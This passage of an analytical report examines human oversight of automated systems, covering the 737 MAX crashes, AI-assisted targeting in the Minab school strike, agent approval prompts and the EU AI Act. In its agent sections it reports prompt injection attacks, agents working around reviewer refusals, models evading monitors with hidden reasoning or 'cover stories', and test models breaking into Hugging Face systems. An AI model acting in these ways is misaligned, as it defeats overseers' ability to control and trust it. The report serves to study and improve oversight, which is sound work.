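Time is measured from when the system makes the error. Diagnosing means working out what has gone wrong and which response fits. The system's response time is the delay between the person's action and its effect, such as the time a car takes to stop after the driver presses the brake.

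Suppose a hospital's software sends each discharge letter as the patient leaves. One patient leaves at four in the afternoon and will take the next tablets at ten that night, so a doctor has six hours to correct any error in the letter. If the doctor opens it at seven, then spends fifteen minutes checking the ward notes and another fifteen finding a telephone number, the call is made at half past seven. The correction arrives in time if the patient answers, but too late if the patient doesn't hear the message until the next morning.

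An average response time can hide corrections that come too late. If a patient takes the tablets six hours after the error, and corrections take four hours on average but one in five takes more than six, about a fifth of them arrive too late. Even a slow response has to arrive before the harm occurs. In the Tempe crash, the whole response had to fit into a few seconds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. The function was ordinary software, not AI, but Boeing had foreseen that it might activate wrongly and relied on the pilots to deal with it. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines that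 reliance.

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to lift the nose further when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack (meeting the air at a steep angle). Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted, whenever either of two angle-of-attack sensors gave a reading above a threshold, so one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

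Manufacturers classify each possible failure by its severity, and the class determines how strict the safety requirements are. Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure can make an aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. Boeing chose this class because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it immediately without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure includes moving two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor.

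Boeing tested pilots in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the movement, so the pilots encountered none of the fault's other effects.

On the real flights, the same sensor fault also set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also triggered alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Ethiopian crew had a master caution alert as well. Each alert could indicate a different problem and call for a different checklist. The NTSB found that Boeing had not examined, in its safety analysis or simulator tests, how this combination would affect the pilots' choice of procedure.

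The Lion Air crew countered the first ten-second nose-down movement, and about five seconds later the next one began. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted them, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, though the last few only partly. They had several minutes to diagnose the fault, but only because they kept undoing its effects, which took attention they needed for the diagnosis.

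On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor fault. After several nose-down movements, they noticed what was happening and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and they trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing had assumed, but even this crew did not do so immediately.

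Boeing had justified a design decision by assuming, without testing, that pilots would respond well. This assumption kept the hazard in a lower class, so the systems supporting MCAS had to meet only the requirements for that class. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions but did not clearly tell them to account for several alerts occurring at once. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had warned that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for validating these assumptions and to require manufacturers to use those methods.

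Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, published in October 2019, also listed the incorrect assumptions about the crew's response among the contributing factors. In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic.

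The NTSB's report relied on preliminary accident findings and, as the NTSB said when it issued the recommendations, did not analyse the pilots' actions. It cannot show how much the alerts contributed to either crash, but it gives AI deployers good reason to test overseers under the conditions in which the failure will occur. A hospital repeats Boeing's omission if it tests its doctors in a quiet room, with only the letter in front of them, when they tend to encounter the real errors during a night shift with several patients waiting.

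### How many items one person can check

Even when each item leaves enough time for a check, a fast system can produce more items than its reviewers can handle. If a check takes two minutes, one reviewer can handle 30 items an hour, or 240 in eight hours. A system that takes 5,000 actions a day therefore needs 21 reviewers (5,000 / 240, rounded up). An organisation that hires fewer cannot give every action a two-minute check.

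| Reviewers | Time per item if they check everything | Items they can check for two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 121 seconds | 5,000 |
| 10 | 58 seconds | 2,400 |
| 5 | 29 seconds | 1,200 |
| 1 | 6 seconds | 240 |

Five reviewers have 29 seconds for each item. If they spend two minutes on each instead, and nothing may proceed without approval, the backlog grows by 3,800 items a day. After five days it reaches 19,000 items, which would take them almost 16 more days to clear even if the system stopped producing new ones.

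Five reviewers could also check 1,200 items properly and let the rest through. Suppose 2% of actions contain an error, which comes to 100 errors a day, and a full check catches 90% of errors. Twenty-one reviewers checking every item would stop 90 errors a day. Five reviewers would stop about 22 if they chose their 1,200 items at random, or 54 if a screening method put 60 of the errors among those items. With only five reviewers, a manager who reports the 90% detection rate measured on full checks overstates the protection, with or without screening.

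Twenty-one reviewers is also an underestimate, because people need breaks. If reviewers spend 80% of a shift checking, the system needs 27 of them. If it runs every day of the week and they work five days, it needs 37, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. If the system doubles its output, it needs twice as many. An organisation that bought the system to save labour may not want to pay for so many people.

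### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and recommends targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and could have reviewed targets before the war.

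Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, cites a Washington Post report that Maven's capacity rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000 after it incorporated large language models. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day for two minutes each would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If confirming what a building is used for takes an hour, the same number of targets would require 625 people.

On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. American databases still listed the site as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, although walls had apparently separated the school from the base by 2017.

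Press accounts disagree about what part AI and haste played. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. The officials cited bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. Target-list work that had once taken hours took minutes, and the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra confirmation. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

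Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a different account, based largely on former military leaders. They said the compound would have been on a list of fixed targets that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers had examined. Human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They were describing normal practice, which does not establish what happened in this case. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to earlier American strikes on civilians, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people.

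If Semafor's sources are right, the main problem may have been the outdated record rather than a lack of time. The reviewers had a day or two, but a longer look at the same record would not have revealed a school. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. A reviewer who looked outside the database might have found it in minutes. Bloomberg's account is compatible with this, since people in a hurry are less likely to consult a second source.

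Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The officials Torpey cites said some users had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, but they could not explain why. If so, those users were relying on a safeguard that Palantir said it did not provide. Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

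The role of Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, is also in dispute. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, describes it as part of Maven and says Maven used it to rank targets. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up target lists. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes AI helped with the targeting but a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if he is right, that would not establish what that person knew, how long they had or whether they could have removed the site from the list.

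The Pentagon could answer some of these questions, but O'Connor reports that it had not released its findings by 26 November. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been almost complete for months. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that, in October, senior officials intended to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the midterm elections. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Torpey reports that, in the mission's view, American forces had not taken every practicable step to check what the building was used for. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

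### Authority, penalties and a safe state

An overseer with enough time also needs the power to act. The first requirement is authority to stop the system without having to persuade someone else, who may be busy or asleep. A stop button, which the law sometimes requires, does not by itself give the overseer that authority. If a ward pharmacist has to ask a manager before switching off the letter-writing tool, the manager's reply time counts toward the time needed to intervene.

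Someone also has to be responsible for stopping the system after serious harm, even if the people running it want to continue. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary on the Iran war, criticises the Pentagon for speeding up its strikes without a rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would take the decision to pause away from commanders under pressure to keep up the pace.

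Overseers also need protection from punishment for reasonable delays. In the earlier example, the reviewer should stop any case with more than a one in eleven chance of being dangerous. Near that threshold, about ten stops out of eleven will prove unnecessary, although each was the right decision at the time. If a manager criticises the reviewer for those ten, the reviewer will learn to wait for stronger evidence and will let more dangerous cases through. Managers can easily count the delays, but an injury may appear weeks later in another hospital or never reach the reviewer's record.

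It is fairer to judge reviewers by whether they had good grounds for stopping, given what they could have known. The organisation should still count unnecessary stops, because a reviewer who stops everything makes the system useless. But it should use the count to improve reviewers' evidence and training before using it against any of them.

The system also needs a safe state, one in which it can remain without causing further harm. An unsent letter is fairly safe for a few hours, but after a week the GP may continue a medicine that the hospital stopped. A driverless car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. If a hospital switches off its letter-writing tool, doctors have to write the letters themselves, so the hospital needs enough doctors who still know how.

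The Ethiopian Airlines flight is an extreme case of stopping in an unsafe state. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had instructed MAX pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them set to cutout for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and then apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a nose-down position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the nose dropped.

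### Buying time

An overseer has more time if someone can undo the action. The overseer can check a reversible action afterwards, provided the correction comes before the harm. A hospital can replace a wrong letter until the patient acts on it, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment until the recipient withdraws the money. No one can undo a missile strike or make strangers forget a published medical record, so irreversible actions need a check beforehand. Some actions are reversible only for a while or in small numbers. On Lion Air 610, the pilots could counter each stabiliser movement until the last few.

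Organisations can give overseers more time to prevent harm by holding each action for a set period. This mostly delays correct actions. If 2% of letters contain a serious error, 49 of every 50 delayed letters have none. The delay is also useless if nobody checks the action during it. Waiting does more harm in some cases than in others, so a single waiting period for everything is wasteful. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in an hour, whereas a fixed compound that has been on a target list for years will probably still be there after another day of verification.

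Limits on a system's actions can reduce the harm it does before someone intervenes. A system that takes 5,000 actions a day takes about 625 in the three hours its overseer might need to notice a fault and stop it. A limit of 50 actions an hour would reduce that to 150, but it would also cut the system's daily output to 1,200 actions. A limit can also apply to a single action, such as the largest payment that software may make. Boeing's revised MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares readings from the two sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so pilots no longer have to counter repeated movements.

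In a staged release, an organisation gives a new version to a few users first and extends it to others if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a new model omits a stopped medicine from 1% of letters. If the hospital uses it for all 10,000 letters a month, about 100 will contain the error, compared with about five if it starts with one ward that writes 500.

Rare faults can easily pass through such a stage. An error that occurs in one letter in a thousand has only about a 39% chance of appearing among the ward's 500 letters in the first month. For a 95% chance, the hospital would need about 3,000 letters, or six months on that ward, and someone would have to check every letter well enough to recognise the error. If the new version also fixes an old defect, patients on the other wards remain exposed to it for those six months.

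## Human approval of AI agents with known weaknesses

An *AI agent* carries out a sequence of actions, such as running code, sending email or filling in web forms, towards a goal that a person has set. Developers sell agents knowing that outsiders can sometimes hijack them. One safeguard they rely on is the *approval prompt*, in which the agent asks a person for permission before it takes an action.

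### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, email or shared file, and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text. Developers train the model to follow the request and treat the page as information, but the model has little besides that training to distinguish them. Database programmers had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms, and they largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has built an equally reliable separation into a general-purpose language model.

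OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent built into the Atlas browser. OpenAI had trained a second model to attack the agent, and one of that model's attacks began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the email and followed the instructions in it. The agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive and never wrote the reply.

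OpenAI retrains its agent to resist the attacks it finds, but says prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Google DeepMind said in 2025 that no model is completely immune and that it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the company's automated check on agents' actions "does not eliminate risk".

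Models have nevertheless become much more resistant to hidden instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share the model withstood in internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, from the same family, withstood 97.13%.

However, an attacker can try more than once. Real attempts are not independent, but if they were, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and about 330 against Astra. A direct measurement is more useful. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, compared with 27% for Sol. Ordinary web pages are far less hostile than this collection, but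 an attacker can put the same text in front of thousands of agents and may need only one to follow it.

### What the person has to do

OpenAI released Operator, its first agent for using websites, in January 2025 as a trial for a limited group of users. It processed screenshots, controlled a cursor and keyboard, and gave the user three ways to intervene.

*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that Operator had to ask for approval before the last step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as putting an item in a shopping cart.

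Exempting intermediate steps from approval spares the user many pointless questions, but some attacks do their harm during those steps. An approval prompt protects only against actions that someone thought to designate as requiring approval. Fortune (2025) describes a demonstration against Atlas in which clicking a button on a web page secretly changed the user's clipboard. Cross mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed attackers to extract data without any action by the user.

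On sensitive sites such as email, Operator also required supervision through a "watch mode", which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This confirms that the user is present, but not that they are paying attention. Uber's safety operator in Tempe was in the driver's seat but looking away from the road before the fatal 2018 crash.

The third safeguard let the user take over the browser. Operator handed control to the user when a site required a password or payment details, which kept that information from the agent. Taking over to stop a mistake is harder because the user has to notice the mistake in the few seconds before the agent's next click.

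The agent also writes the question that the user has to answer. In a case that OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) presents as a successful defence, Operator found a planted email and asked the user before acting on it. But Operator repeated the attacker's false story as fact, describing the message as "an email from you" about a survey the user had requested. The user may trust this summary and approve the attack, unless they remember that they sent no such email. A safer approval request would show the sender's address and the link's destination, taken directly from the email by ordinary software rather than the agent.

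### How often the agent asks and how often the person refuses

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly have been from about 2% to 11%.

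OpenAI then tested the approval prompts on 607 tasks involving risky actions. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, averaged over 20 categories. This figure describes the agent's behaviour, and the protection also depends on the user:

share of harmful actions stopped = share the agent asks about × share of those the person refuses

Suppose an agent like Operator performs 10,000 tasks and would make 500 serious errors.

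| Agent asks | Person refuses | Errors stopped | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 98% | 451 | 49 |
| 92% | 50% | 230 | 270 |
| 92% | 10% | 46 | 454 |

OpenAI states in its system card that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. By this report's calculation, a reduction that large would require users to refuse about 98% of the harmful actions the agent asked about, unless having to ask also led the model to avoid some mistakes. The card does not describe any test of how users answered.

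Operator also had an automated monitor that paused the agent when the screen seemed to contain an injection. It caught 76 of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. Even with error rates this low, only about 3% of the warnings would be correct if one screen in 10,000 contained an attack. Users who found that most warnings were false would have reason to dismiss later ones.

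The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra measures the rate of bad outcomes instead of how often the agent asks for approval. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the rates are much higher than in normal use. It compared results with and without a *confirmation policy*, which tells the agent when it must get the user's approval.

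| Outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, any bad outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, leaked data | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy removed more than half of the older model's bad outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's. Astra may already ask when it should without being told. Its remaining errors may also be ones it does not recognise as needing approval, since an agent that mistakes a stranger for a colleague has no reason to ask before sending a file. Better training did far more for Astra than the instruction to consult the user. OpenAI has since released a newer generation, with its own *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so these rates do not describe its latest generation.

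### What Claude Code's users do with approval prompts

The best data on how people respond to agents' approval requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. It originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%.

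As with the approval rates on the two hospital wards, a 97% approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands in a programming session are routine, such as running a test. The increase from 93% does not prove it either, partly because users who switch the prompts off are no longer counted.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, so they do not approve everything. But they often reject a plan because they want a different feature or approach. Reading a plan and forming an opinion about it is easier than spotting one destructive command among fifty harmless ones.

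More experienced users grant the agent more freedom. Resilient Cyber, summarising an Anthropic study from early 2026, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. According to notes on the same study at jc-aiwiki, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. These users seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening. That may be a better use of their attention, but it removes the guarantee that a person agrees before anything happens. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that some users may simply be changing a strict default to suit their preferences.

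Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62% of users have at some point used this mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

### A seeded test with 1,053 people

Anthropic had an outside vendor test whether people notice a dangerous request. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

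Anthropic gave the same commands to a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, and it blocked 89% of them.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused only six, which suggests that the two checks tended to miss the same commands. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than the classifier alone.

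The test probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no real code or customers to protect. An engineer about to change a live database has more reason to read an approval prompt. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because programmers get more done without interruptions. Still, 13.6% is so low that an organisation relying on approval prompts should have to show that its own staff do much better.

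### Sandboxes and automated reviewers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve. One remedy is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections the agent can reach. If the sandbox has no outside network access, a hijacked agent cannot send secrets to a stranger, even if the user approves the action. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and many useful tasks need network access.

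Anthropic's other remedy, auto mode, replaces most prompts with the classifier, which reviews each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a trial in March 2026, made it the default for most individual and team accounts in August, and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps.

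Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the seeded test because people choose the mode themselves and may choose differently for risky work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

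The classifier also misses some attacks, and improving an automated reviewer can introduce new errors. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

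Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection attacks for Anthropic, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without a reviewer, so nearly all the protection in this test came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without a reviewer and 5.83% with one. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer and replaced the model.

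Blocking an action helps only if the agent accepts the refusal. OpenAI tested what its models did after the reviewer in Codex, its programming agent, turned down a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But when the obstacle was a warning such as "access denied", Astra tried to find a workaround in 19% of runs, and Sol did in 64%. A person who rejects an action also needs assurance that the agent won't reach the same result another way.

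For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. People may review better when they see three important requests a day instead of a hundred trivial ones. But the testers caught only about 17% even when they were fresh, so reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. A second engineer could, for example, compare a list of the records a command will delete with those the team intends to delete.

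### Review that the customer has to arrange

Developers also use contracts to require human checks. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review AI-generated consumer advice in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance before anyone received it. Customers using AI to provide such advice also had to disclose that use. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit and medicine without human review.

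These rules assign the checking to someone who knows the subject, unlike a general notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." But neither policy set an error-detection rate or required the customer to measure one, so a clinic could comply by having a doctor sign whatever the model wrote. The developer knows most about the model's typical errors but does not see the doctor's work, and the doctor may never see the developer's tests.

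Developers can enforce some limits in the product itself. OpenAI told Operator's users not to automate high-consequence decisions such as stock trading, and also trained the model to refuse certain high-risk tasks, including banking transactions. Operator refused 94% of such tasks in a test. It did not refuse them all, but OpenAI could measure and improve the refusal rate, whereas a written policy depends on users reading and obeying it.

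Someone also has to see the results, but a user who approves a hijacked action may never learn that it was hijacked, because an attacker who copies a file leaves the original in place. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for investigating and disclosing such cases. Anthropic's seeded test is a rarer kind of disclosure because it shows how badly the human safeguard performed.

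### The tests from aviation and auditing

An airline's equipment list and an auditor's rules would ask roughly the same things of these arrangements.

| Test | Approval prompts | Policies requiring professional review |
|---|---|---|
| Named defect | Prompt injection and mistaken actions | Usually only a field of use, such as healthcare |
| Specific procedure | Precise for the agent, vague for the user | "Review" |
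| Trained person | Anyone with an account | A professional, with no required training on the model's errors |
| Evidence that it works | Tests of the agent, few tests of people | None required |
| Repair deadline | None | None |

The weakest part of approval prompts is the procedure users are given for checking an action. OpenAI advises Atlas users to verify that an action is correct and that any information they share is appropriate. An instruction modeled on airline crew procedures would be more specific, such as "compare the recipient's address with the one in your original request, and refuse if they differ". A developer could write such an instruction for each type of action and show it in the prompt.

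OpenAI expects to be working on prompt injection for years, so no developer can promise to fix it within three or ten days. But developers can set a deadline for fixing each newly discovered attack. After one testing session revealed new attacks, OpenAI raised the share of them that Operator's monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. Such deadlines would show whether a company keeps up with attackers, even if the underlying weakness remains.

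Permission should also expire when the agent gains access to more systems. In March 2025, less than two months after Operator's release, OpenAI gave selected developers access to the underlying model for use outside the browser. It warned that a prompt injection could do more damage there and that the model was "not yet highly reliable" on such tasks, and it recommended human oversight. OpenAI also reassessed the risk and updated the system card. An airline that wanted to fly with the same broken part on a more demanding route would need an entry in its minimum equipment list that covered the new conditions.

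### The companies' case for release

OpenAI argued for releasing Operator in stages because testers could not safely try every harmful action on real websites. A small group of closely monitored users would reveal problems before the wider public encountered them. Operator refused the riskiest tasks, and several safeguards covered the rest. OpenAI's later system card for an o3-based version of Operator lists four defences against prompt injection: a hardened model, a monitor, confirmations and watch mode. The argument for staged release is reasonable if the company discovers the failures that get through, but it may often miss attacks designed to go unnoticed.

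Anthropic argues that auto mode is at least as safe as permission prompts are in actual use. That is a low standard, given the 13.6%, but it is the relevant comparison for someone who would otherwise approve everything or turn the prompts off. Like the argument that AI drafts are safer than doctors' own letters, this argument does not depend on human review improving safety.

OpenAI had to justify launching GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability, after a recent security failure. Earlier in 2026, unreleased OpenAI models working on difficult hacking exercises had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments. OpenAI also restricted access to the most advanced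 hacking capabilities. Before the launch, it argued that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that Astra's were stronger still. If OpenAI is right about the safeguards, the models were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been in its public products.

### Whether to release the strongest models at all

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources described the models as difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared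 that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

One proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies that develop them and give outsiders access only through products for fields such as science and mathematics. This would keep the models away from criminals and most hostile web pages. It would also replace millions of untrained overseers with a smaller number of specialists. But the specialists would supervise agents with access to the company's research and computers, and a model that hides what it is doing can mislead them too. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

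An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

In OpenAI's internal oversight of Astra, software monitors everything the agents do with tools, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff who can stop the work. Those staff depend on the monitor, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade it when testers told it to. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have gone further, hiding their reasoning or writing a "cover story" for the people who read it. OpenAI and Anthropic could plant known misbehaviour in internal runs and count how often the staff on call stop it.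 As with any seeded test, a good result would be weak evidence that staff could stop deception too subtle for the designers to think of.

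## What the law requires, and who answers when oversight fails

Developers and deployers adopted most of the human checks described so far voluntarily and could drop them. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and some AI in products such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it.

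A tool that drafts discharge letters would be high-risk if it were a medical device that an outside body had to assess before sale, but a vendor may be able to sell it as clerical software instead. Suppose that a hospital in the EU uses a high-risk one.

### Repair comes before oversight

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, and it puts the measures in order:

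1. The provider must eliminate or reduce each identified risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, the provider must add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate.
3. The provider must give deployers information about the system and, where appropriate, training.

If a model omits stopped medicines, the provider would first have to try to fix the omissions, perhaps by having ordinary software build the medication list from the drug chart. It could rely on the doctor who signs the letters only for the omissions that remained. This rule is stricter than the one for aircraft, which lets an airline fly with a faulty part it could have replaced that morning, but Article 9 sets no deadline for the repair.

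Providers can also dispute what is technically feasible under this rule, and Article 9 covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and for most stand-alone systems no outside body reviews that judgement before sale. Providers must test their systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but Article 9 does not expressly require them to include the overseer in the test. A provider could therefore measure how often a model leaves out a medicine without measuring how often doctors notice the omission.

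### What the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
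- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Most items on this list correspond to the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. The item on automation bias is the least likely to help. In experiments by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, training people about the bias did not reduce omission errors, and signing a letter that lacks the stop instruction is an omission error.

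A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

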